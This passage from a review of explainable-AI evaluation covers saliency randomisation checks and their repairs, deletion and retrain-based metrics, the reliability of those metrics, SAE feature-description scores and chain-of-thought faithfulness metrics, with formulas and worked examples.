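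The choice of task also does not explain why, in the original experiments, the gradient passed on the same images on which guided backpropagation failed. If correct maps of the trained and random networks look alike on those images, the gradient should have failed as well.

### How noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, offer an explanation: noisy maps pass more easily. Their argument starts from the formula for SSIM. For a patch A of one map and the matching patch B of another, it is

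SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the means are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected size of this number is smallest when the covariance is zero. Maps made of independent random numbers have zero covariance. Pure noise therefore gets the best possible result, although it contains no information about the network. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for a normalised squared error.

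The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, in which noise scored close to zero, had already pointed to this problem.

A map that is only partly noise can also benefit. Suppose that every map is the sum of a pattern with variance 1 that doesn't depend on the network and noise with variance v that is redrawn independently whenever the weights change. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is then 1/(1 + v). This is 1 without noise, a clear failure, but falls to 0.2 when v = 4, which looks like a pass even though the only informative part of the map hasn't changed.

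The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise. Gradient×input shares some of this noise, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad share less of it. When Binder and colleagues ran the test with the normalised squared error, the gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2, the value for unrelated maps that average zero. This means that the score cannot separate a map's noise from its response to the network, so a lower similarity is not evidence of a better method. It does not prove that the gradient passed only because of noise.

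### What a randomised network keeps

A good method can also fail the test, because randomising the top layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the randomised upper layers. If a pixel does not affect φ(x), it cannot affect the output, whatever weights g has. A correct map must therefore give that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomisation.

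They show this for VGG-16, using LRP and five sets of random weights above layer 12. Smooth areas such as the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant in the maps, and the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed visible.

Strongly activated regions also tend to keep their influence. Consider a unit in the first randomised layer, which adds up its inputs with random, normally distributed weights centred on zero. Suppose that n_L of the inputs are large and n_S are small, and that every large one is at least K times as large as every small one. If the large inputs make a positive contribution in total, then the probability that the small ones contribute as much or more is at most

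(1/π) · arctan(√(n_S/n_L)/K).

For groups of equal size and K = 10, this probability is about 3%. The parts of the image that activated φ most strongly will therefore probably still dominate the map, even though the class scores have changed. The theorem covers a single unit, but Binder and colleagues also estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 photographs and found them to be generally low.

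ResNets keep even more, because their skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. Randomising the layer leaves this copy of the input untouched. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, and the LRP maps barely changed. The network had changed only a little, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

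These arguments apply most strongly to unsigned maps. Randomising the weights leaves the large contributions in the same places but changes the sign of many of them, so a signed map of the evidence for a class should still change a good deal.

### A conflict with occlusion

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two rankings of explanation methods. They scored the methods' maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks with an occlusion test, a deletion metric that replaces the 30 top-ranked regions with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation and LRP had done worse than these methods in the randomisation test.

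Binder and colleagues attribute the gap to the noise and the preserved activations, but occlusion may also have contributed. Blurring removes edges and texture but hardly alters a smooth patch, so this metric could reward any map that marks edges, whether or not the map depends on the network. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces somewhat implausible images and that its results vary with the replacement. They add that a randomised network is even further from anything people use, which makes it unclear what practical property the randomisation test measures.

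They still accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, and they recommend using the similarity score to check whether randomisation has any effect, but not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest comparing only the pixels that the unrandomised layers respond to, or leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Either correction would have to be adapted to the architecture, whereas the original test works on any network.

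### Smooth MPRT and efficient MPRT

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two general repairs. Smooth MPRT (sMPRT) deals with noise by averaging the maps before comparing them:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ Φ(x + ηᵢ, f), (1/N) Σᵢ Φ(x + ηᵢ, f̂) ).

Here Φ is the explanation method, f the trained network, f̂ the randomised one, and the ηᵢ are N samples of random noise added to the image. Noise in the maps tends to cancel out in the averages, while a stable pattern remains. The results changed little beyond N = 50.

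Efficient MPRT (eMPRT) does without a similarity measure. It compares the complexity ξ of the map before and after randomising the whole network:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), with ξ(e) = −Σ_b p_b log p_b.

To compute the complexity ξ, one sorts the map's values into bins (100 in these experiments) and takes the entropy of the shares p_b, where p_b is the share of values in bin b. The entropy is zero if all values fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly over all bins. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more complex when the network is fully randomised, because a random network has no informative decision to explain, so a positive q counts as good.

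For example, a map of eight pixels might have six values in one bin and two in another, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the values are spread evenly over four bins after randomisation, the entropy is 2 bits and q = (2 − 0.81)/0.81, or about 1.5. A map of pure noise already has high entropy and can hardly become more complex, so it scores close to zero. This removes the advantage that noise had in the original test.

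With sMPRT, the similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose substantially, as the noise argument predicts, while those of guided backpropagation and one version of LRP hardly changed. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that sMPRT removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

With eMPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. No method came first across all the networks and datasets. Hedström and colleagues included random maps as a control, and these ranked lower under eMPRT than under the original test. In some settings, though, they still finished narrowly ahead of GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

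The researchers also rated the tests on a scale from 0 to 1, according to whether their results stay stable under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. All three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. In each of 16 combinations of task and explanation methods, at least one of the new versions beat the original, but each new version also lost to the original in four combinations. This is a modest improvement, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

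### What the repairs leave open

sMPRT needs about 50 times as many maps as the original test, and it evaluates something other than the map that a user would see. Because SmoothGrad averages in the same way, applying sMPRT to the plain gradient amounts to applying the original test to SmoothGrad. If noise is a real defect of gradient maps, removing it before the evaluation hides the defect.

eMPRT needs only two maps per image, but it ignores where the values are. If randomisation moved all the importance from a bird to a branch and kept the same set of values, the entropy would stay the same and q would be zero, although the map had changed completely. The result can also depend on the number of bins and, as Hedström and colleagues note, on features of the data such as the size of the objects.

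The order in which layers are randomised also affects the results. Binder and colleagues had suggested that randomising from the bottom up might be better, because it destroys the strong activations first. Hedström and colleagues found that accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either order, but that every method looked more sensitive from the bottom up. Guided backpropagation and LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected from the top down, also changed. This is only partly a correction, because starting with the early layers makes it harder to see that guided backpropagation largely ignores the late ones. A comparison with a fully random network, as in eMPRT, cannot reveal this fault.

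Later users have not always been careful with these scores. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) applied all three tests to GradCAM maps from 90 versions of three image networks, taken at different stages of training. All the scores were zero or very small. Göller and colleagues treated low scores as good on all three tests, although a low eMPRT score is poor by its original definition. They then concluded that the tests were unsuitable for GradCAM, even though a similarity of zero would be a perfect pass in the original test.

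*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote-sensing images, calls randomisation metrics robust because the characteristics of the input data hardly affect them. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments are evidence against this. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) takes low correlations after randomisation as a sign that its maps depend strongly on the model, but noise would also produce low correlations.

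### Which of the 2018 verdicts hold

Adebayo and colleagues hoped their paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods", but many readers took it as a list of methods to use and methods to avoid.

The gradient and GradCAM still pass, in that their maps respond to the weights, but this is no longer a reason to think them better than other methods whose maps do the same. The evidence for GradCAM was already mixed, because its SSIM stayed high on Inception v3.

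The mixed verdict on integrated gradients and gradient×input also holds. Users of these methods should therefore look at signed maps and, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend, compare the maps with and without the multiplier. No critic disputes the more general warning that a person cannot tell by eye whether a map depends on the network.

The verdict on guided backpropagation needs the most revision. The original claim that its maps do not change at all is wrong, because Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested, including this one, responds to randomisation to some degree. The narrower claim, that the maps largely ignore the layers which make the decision, has better support. High similarity after randomising the top layers is weak evidence for it, because Binder and colleagues showed that a correct map would keep some similarity too. The panda experiment by Nie and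 colleagues is stronger evidence, because the decision changed while the weights and the guided map stayed the same or, in the map's case, almost the same. This experiment and their theory of how the method copies the input are good reasons not to use guided backpropagation to find out why a network chose one class over another, but they are not reasons to reject it for showing which parts of an image the early layers respond to.

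## Checking metrics by their repeatability and mutual agreement

Scores from the randomisation test depend on the tester's choices, and so do the deletion scores that Tomsett and colleagues examined in 2019. The researchers had no ground truth, so they could test only how reliable the deletion scores were, using statistics that psychologists developed for testing people.

### Images as raters

In psychological testing, several raters may give the same battery of tests to one person. In the analogy that Tomsett and colleagues draw, the network is the person, each saliency method is a test, and the metric is the scheme for scoring the tests. Each image is a rater who administers the whole battery. This leads to three kinds of reliability:

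- **Inter-rater reliability:** whether a metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order on different images.
- **Inter-method reliability:** whether a metric's scores for different methods rise and fall together from image to image.
- **Internal consistency:** whether different metrics agree about the maps of the same method.

Psychologists also measure test-retest reliability by giving the same test twice. Tomsett and colleagues left this out because their network and saliency methods always return the same output for the same input.

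### AOPC, faithfulness correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

They studied two metrics. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is a deletion metric that averages the drop in the network's confidence over all the deletion steps:

AOPC = ⟨ (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, with k running from 1 to L.

Here f is the probability the network gives to its top class, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replaced pixels, L is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. If f starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in three steps, the drops from the starting value are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the AOPC is 1.4/4 = 0.35. A high AOPC is good if the tester replaces the most relevant pixels first, and a low AOPC is good if the tester replaces the least relevant first.

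The other metric, faithfulness correlation, replaces one pixel at a time and restores it before going on to the next:

F = ⟨ρ(R, Δ)⟩, with Δᵢ = f(x) − f(xᵢ).

R is the list of importance values in the map, Δᵢ is the drop in confidence when only pixel i is replaced, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. F is 1 if the drops rise linearly with the importance values, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

For inter-rater reliability they used Krippendorff's alpha:

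α = 1 − D_o/D_e.

D_o is the disagreement between images in how the methods rank, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

### The experiment on CIFAR-10

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They explained its output for all 10,000 test images with four methods: the absolute gradient, gradient×input, deep Taylor decomposition, and DeepSHAP, which estimates a pixel's average contribution over different sets of other pixels. They added an edge detector as a baseline. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. For AOPC, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels.

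Replacing the most relevant pixels first put gradient×input top with the average colour and DeepSHAP top with random colours. Replacing the least relevant pixels first gave the same ranking with both kinds of replacement, but it was the reverse of the ranking from replacing the most relevant first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, DeepSHAP came third and gradient×input came last.

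They offer two explanations for the reversal. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour. Replacing these areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs, so the map scores well when its lowest-valued pixels are replaced first. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible, so the same map scores badly when its highest-valued pixels are replaced first.

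The second explanation concerns the negative values that gradient×input and DeepSHAP give to pixels they treat as evidence against the class. These pixels are removed first in the least-relevant-first order, and both methods did worse than a random order on that test. But they did better than random on the 1,600 images for which the network's confidence was 0.8 or lower. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, and removing evidence against the class can hardly raise its confidence further on those.

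Alpha was low in every setting:

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The AOPC values are for 100 replaced pixels. The highest alpha, 0.48, means that the images' rankings disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. Part of this agreement comes from the edge detector, which was at the same end of the ranking for most images. But alpha rose steadily from 0.29 at 20 replaced pixels to 0.48 at 100, which is less than a tenth of the image, so it might have risen further with more pixels replaced.

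Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one model on one task. They present the results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable and recommend that users run the same checks on their own data and models.

### Whether changing rankings are errors

Alpha may be low because the metric is noisy or because the quality of the methods really varies from image to image. For example, gradient×input gives a value near zero to any pixel of average colour because the network's inputs were standardised, so it may work well for a bright red truck and badly for a grey one. A valid metric would then rank it lower for the grey truck, which would reduce alpha.

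The analogy with raters is weakest here. Raters in a psychological test judge the same person taking the same test, so their disagreement is a sign of error. But a saliency method produces a new map for every image, and those maps may not be equally good.

Scoring the same map several times can isolate the metric's own noise. Tomsett and colleagues dismissed test-retest reliability because the network and the methods are deterministic, but their replacement colours were random. Repeating the scores with new colours would have shown how much of the low alpha was due to chance. Hedström and colleagues later built such repetition into MetaQuantus, a framework that deliberately disturbs a metric's inputs.

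When alpha is low, whatever the cause, a doctor who has one scan and several saliency maps learns little from average scores about which map to trust. A developer can still report a clear winner, because averages over 10,000 images are very precise.

### Whether disagreeing metrics are errors

Deleting the most relevant pixels first tests whether the network needed the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, while deleting the least relevant first tests whether it could do without those ranked lowest. An explanation can do well on the first test and badly on the second, as with comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the review example. So if the two tests rank explanations in opposite orders, that alone doesn't show that either test is invalid.

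The edge detector's good score is more worrying, because a user who chose a method by that score would end up with one that gives the same map for every network. The score may still be correct for these maps, if this network doesn't need areas of even colour.

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores of different metrics across images, separately for each method. Faithfulness correlation agreed only weakly with the most-relevant-first AOPC, with correlations between 0 and 0.34. Scores from the two ways of replacing pixels agreed better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, as expected when the same pixels are removed.

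The correlations between the two AOPC orders ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. A high score is good in one order and bad in the other. If the correlations use the raw scores, as the definitions suggest, these positive correlations mean that a method tends to do well in one order on the images where it does badly in the other. A likely reason is that the network's confidence falls easily on some images, whichever pixels one removes. The pictures of frogs fit this explanation, since their maps scored better than those of other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first and worse when the least relevant were removed first.

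Fragile images would also make the scores of different saliency methods rise and fall together, which Tomsett and colleagues count as inter-method reliability. A high correlation may therefore result more from the images than from the metric.

Metrics can also agree because they are nearly the same calculation. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared 14 metrics on nine saliency methods and three dummy maps, such as random noise. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was between 0.94 and 1 for two metrics of how concentrated a map is, and between 0.88 and 1 for two metrics of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Stassin and colleagues call such pairs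 potentially redundant. Their agreement is not evidence that either metric measures quality, because a concentrated map can highlight the wrong pixels.

The psychometric approach has had successors, including a scheme by Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) for checking the reliability of saliency metrics on ImageNet.

### Unnatural images and retraining

Some of the disagreement may arise because deletion metrics produce unnatural images, which can lower a network's confidence even if the missing pixels were unimportant. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates this by scoring random noise alongside the other maps, and attributes part of the drop in confidence to the isolated replaced pixels.

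In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, describe the steps:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, say 30%, with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Low accuracy is good, because it suggests that the map found the pixels with the information.

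The new network is trained on damaged images, so it no longer makes errors merely because an image is damaged. But ROAR takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a new network for each method and each share of pixels removed. It also scores only a method as a whole, so Tomsett and colleagues could not use it to study individual maps.

A deeper problem is that the maps explain the original network, but their score depends on the new network's accuracy. Suppose that two patches of each image both reveal the class, and the original network uses only the left one, so a correct map highlights that patch. When the left patch is removed, the new network learns to use the right patch and stays accurate, so the correct map gets a bad score.

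Song and colleagues construct a case in which ROAR scores an uninformative map above an informative one. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. The informative map shows which pixel a model relies on, and half of the models rely on the second, which is unrelated to the label. For these models, ROAR removes the second pixel, and the label can still be read from the first. The uninformative map ranks the first pixel higher for every model, so ROAR always removes the pixel that determines the label and gives this map the better score. ROAR therefore measures which pixels contain information about the label, and these may not be the pixels the model relies on.

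### Information in the shape of the removed area

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another source of error in ROAR. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces the object with a patch of fixed colour. A new network trained on these altered images can still classify them by the position of the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

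They describe this with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that shows which pixels were removed, and x′ the damaged image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The last is the extra class information the mask would give someone who already has the damaged image. If every removed pixel has the same fixed colour, the damaged image reveals the mask, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all the class information in the mask.

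The effect can be large. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any image pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The proposed fix, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed area hard to recognise. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12, and adds a little noise. If the direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 0.5 before the noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves a system of linear equations to find the values.

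Rong and colleagues tested this on eight methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and three variants of each that combine the maps of several noisy copies of the image. With a fixed replacement colour, the rankings from the two deletion orders had a rank correlation of −0.01, so they were unrelated. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. The new filling also made retraining almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time for one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Without retraining, the rankings from the two deletion orders have a correlation of 0.58.

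This is a large improvement, but still far from full agreement. Rong and colleagues doubt that full agreement is desirable, since one method might be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

Greater agreement between the two orders also does not necessarily mean greater validity. The new filling could favour any map that only marks edges, as the blurred patches could in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test. Such a map could do well in both orders, and the orders would then agree because they share a bias.

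### Blurring the maps

Song and colleagues found a bias of this sort in both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred saliency maps before scoring them. The blurring used neither the network nor the images, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it could not add information about the network, yet it usually improved the scores. They tested two kinds of blurring on three datasets, with nine kinds of map and three fractions of pixels removed, which gave 81 comparisons for each kind of blurring. ROAR scores improved in 74 comparisons with one kind and 76 with the other, and ROAD scores improved in 76 and 78.

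This does not quite prove that the metrics were wrong. Blurring adds no information, but it can make a noisy map more accurate, just as averaging several noisy measurements gives a better one. A blurred gradient may therefore be a better guide to the important region than the gradient itself.

Their other experiment is more convincing because it used no explanations. On a dataset of bird photographs, they removed half of each image, either as randomly scattered pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. After retraining, the accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle. Both removals were random, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the removed area. Neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a network can infer much of what was in scattered holes but not what was in a large one. A method that produces compact maps therefore has an advantage in ROAR, whether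 or not its maps are correct.

### Combining the two deletion orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give an example of metrics disagreeing. They ranked integrated gradients, LRP and the plain gradient under four setups. Integrated gradients came first when patches from other training images replaced the most relevant regions, and also when a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, repainted the least relevant ones. It came last in the other two setups, which swapped the two kinds of replacement.

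They first measured how reliable each kind of replacement is by removing regions in random order and averaging, over the whole process, the probability that the network gave to the original class. A high value means that the network can still use what remains. The value depends on the network as well as the replacement. Of two networks with the same architecture, the standard one lost confidence quickly when the average colour filled the removed regions, while the one with a more elaborate training procedure stayed confident on heavily damaged images. A person looking at the images could not have predicted this difference. The choice of replacement had the largest effect (a typical variation of 0.19), followed by the number of regions (0.07), the network (0.06) and the shape of the regions (0.04).

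Sorting the setups by this number put those with similar rankings next to each other. Blücher and colleagues also found that under conditions where one deletion order distinguishes the methods poorly, the other does it well. They therefore combined the two into a score, symmetric relevance gain, which rewards a wide gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves. A harsher replacement pulls both curves down, so much of its effect cancels out in the gap. With this score, the rankings were consistent across 40 combinations of replacement and other settings.

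This repair restores the most agreement, partly because it reports only the gap between the two orders. A method that finds the necessary pixels but misjudges the dispensable ones can get the same gap as a method with the opposite fault. The score suits a developer who wants one stable ranking, but someone who cares about only one of the two properties still needs the separate curves.

### Repeating the scores of neuron descriptions

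Repeatability has become a concern for explanations of language models too. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few active features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can understand, such as legal language. To test this, they have one language model read texts that activate a feature and describe the feature. A second model then uses the description to predict how the feature behaves on other texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the auto-interpretability score. Researchers use these scores to decide which SAE design gives the most interpretable features.

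van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how repeatable these scores are. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 features in each experiment, and applied four metrics:

- **Simulation** correlates the predicted activation of each word or word fragment with the real one.
- **Detection** tests whether the second model can tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.
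- **Fuzzing** tests whether it can tell if the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity** tests whether high activations occur only in texts that fit the description.

They then changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts (the corpus), the random draw of example texts from it, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. For each change they computed the intraclass correlation coefficient:

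ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

The first variance is between different features' typical scores, and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. If they are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which counts as good, while values below 0.5 count as poor. In the results below, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
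|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model that writes descriptions | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of descriptions | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Changing the corpus is like changing the image in Tomsett and colleagues' study. A feature for programming code may be easy to describe using one corpus but hardly appear in another, so a change in score isn't necessarily an error. Redrawing texts at random from the same corpus is a cleaner test, because the choice of texts shouldn't affect the score. Simulation and purity had their worst results on this test, with an ICC of about zero.

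A low ICC shows that the scores cannot reliably distinguish these features. The top-ten lists confirm this, because the lists from two random draws shared no more features than expected by chance, whether ranked by simulation, detection or purity. The individual scores may not be very inaccurate, however. If all the features were about equally easy to describe, the variance between them would be small, and even a small error would bring the ICC close to zero.

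van der Ben and colleagues also compared the effect of the procedure with that of the SAE's design, using three designs. The four changes to the procedure together accounted for more of the variation than the design did, for every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

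They conclude that researchers who use one corpus and one random draw cannot reliably attribute a difference in scores to the design of the SAE. This is convincing for comparisons between papers that use different corpora, but less so when one team tests two designs in the same way, because the team usually compares averages over many features. Averaging over 250 features makes the error about 16 times smaller if the features' errors are independent, and the average scores in the study were fairly stable. The design's small share of the variation in scores may also mean that the three designs are about equally interpretable, which would be a correct result and not a fault of the metrics.

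The evidence is stronger against using the scores to pick out individual features, for example to steer a model's behaviour. For this use, van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and being cautious if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap of the top features is less than twice what chance would produce. They studied only reliability, kept the predicting model fixed, and looked at one layer of each language model. Even if a score is perfectly repeatable, a feature could get it without a good description.

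### Training a model towards one metric

Correlations show whether two metrics agree on existing explanations. One can also change the explanations to improve one metric and see whether the others improve too. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a framework called FaithMATE for chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.

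They used six metrics. Four change the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless filler, or paraphrasing part of it, then measure how much less probable the model's answer becomes. A large drop is good for the first three, but a paraphrase should leave the answer the same. The fifth compares the parts of the question that matter for the answer with those that matter for the reasoning. These five are "contextual" metrics. The sixth, the "parametric" metric, trains the model to unlearn what a step of the reasoning states and checks whether its answer changes.

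For each question, Sun and colleagues had a model write several chains of reasoning and scored them with one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst, and measured the trained model on all six metrics. They repeated this for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

Training towards one of the four damage metrics improved another of the four in 96 of 144 cases, or 67%. This would be about half if the metrics had nothing in common, so they overlap, but not enough for one to replace another. The clearest conflict was that training towards the inserted-mistakes metric made the paraphrase metric worse in 8 of 12 cases. This is because a model whose answer changes after any edit to its reasoning does well, by definition, on inserted mistakes and badly on paraphrases.

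Sun and colleagues also conclude that the parametric metric is the more reliable training target, because improvements carried over from it more consistently. Training towards it improved the contextual metrics in 47 of 55 cases (85%), while training towards the contextual metrics improved the parametric one in 40 of 48 (83%). But the first count excludes one configuration because its contextual scores were exceptionally poor. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes the study, reports the five missing results, only one of which was an improvement. Including them lowers the count to 48 of 60 (80%), so improvements no longer carry over more consistently from the parametric metric. It keeps a smaller advantage, since training towards it improved the four damage metrics in 75% of cases even with the missing results, compared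 with 67% for training towards one of the other three.

Two metrics may also improve together without measuring the same thing. On one of the two question sets, the training made the models more accurate in every configuration, by six to eight percentage points on average. If a model assigns higher probability to its answers, that probability can fall further when someone damages its reasoning, so several metrics could rise together even if the reasoning were no more faithful than before. Sun and colleagues do not claim to have tested whether any of the metrics is valid, since nobody knows the true reasoning to compare them with.

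## Checking metrics by disturbing their inputs on purpose

A good metric's scores must stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, but a metric that gave every explanation a score of 0.7 would meet that requirement and be useless. The scores must also change when something relevant does. Researchers can test this by making a change that ought to affect the score and checking whether it does. Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency methods in this way, by randomising the network and checking whether the map changed. Later researchers disturbed the network, the image or the explanation itself, and checked whether the score changed.

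### Minor and disruptive disturbances

MetaQuantus, a framework by Hedström and colleagues, tests metrics for two faults. A metric lacks noise resilience if its scores change after a minor disturbance, and it lacks "adversary reactivity" if its scores stay the same after a disruptive one. A disturbance is minor if the network still predicts the same class, and disruptive if it predicts a different one. The framework disturbs only the image or the network's weights, because the tester can verify the effect of those disturbances from the prediction.

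The input test adds a random number to every pixel, for example between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor disturbance and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. The model test multiplies every weight by a random number centred on 1, with a small or a large spread. After each disturbance, the framework computes the explanations and their scores again. Four numbers between 0 and 1 summarise the results:

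- **Stable scores (IAC_NR):** the average p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the scores have shifted after minor disturbances. A high p-value means no detectable shift.
- **Changed scores (IAC_AR):** one minus the average p-value after disruptive disturbances.
- **Stable ranks (IEC_NR):** the share of explanation methods that keep their rank after minor disturbances, averaged over the images.
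- **Worse scores (IEC_AR):** the share of scores that get worse after disruptive disturbances.

Their average is the meta-consistency score:

MC = (IAC_NR + IAC_AR + IEC_NR + IEC_AR)/4.

For example, if three methods score 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 on an image, their ranks are 2, 1 and 3. If a minor disturbance changes the scores to 0.80, 0.79 and 0.66, the ranks become 1, 2 and 3. Only the third method keeps its rank, so this image contributes 1/3 to IEC_NR.

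### Ten metrics under test

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on four image datasets: ImageNet, MNIST, Fashion MNIST and handwritten digits pasted onto small photographs. They used a ResNet-18 for ImageNet and smaller convolutional networks for the rest. The metrics scored three explanation methods on ImageNet and six on the other datasets. The table gives the MC scores for two of the datasets, averaged over the input and model tests.

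| Metric | What it measures | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | Fall in the class score as important pixels are replaced | 0.698 | 0.626 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Match between importance and the effect of replacing random sets of pixels | 0.480 | 0.540 |
| Randomisation test | Change in the map when the weights are random | 0.697 | 0.583 |
| Random logit | Change in the map when it explains another class | 0.604 | 0.666 |
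| Local Lipschitz estimate | Stability of the map when the image changes slightly, relative to the size of the change | 0.615 | 0.741 |
| Max-sensitivity | Largest change in the map when the image changes slightly | 0.610 | 0.649 |
| Sparseness | How concentrated the map is | 0.636 | 0.558 |
| Complexity | Entropy of the map | 0.562 | 0.521 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of the importance that lies on the object | 0.580 | 0.552 |
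| Pointing game | Whether the most important pixel lies on the object | 0.537 | 0.586 |

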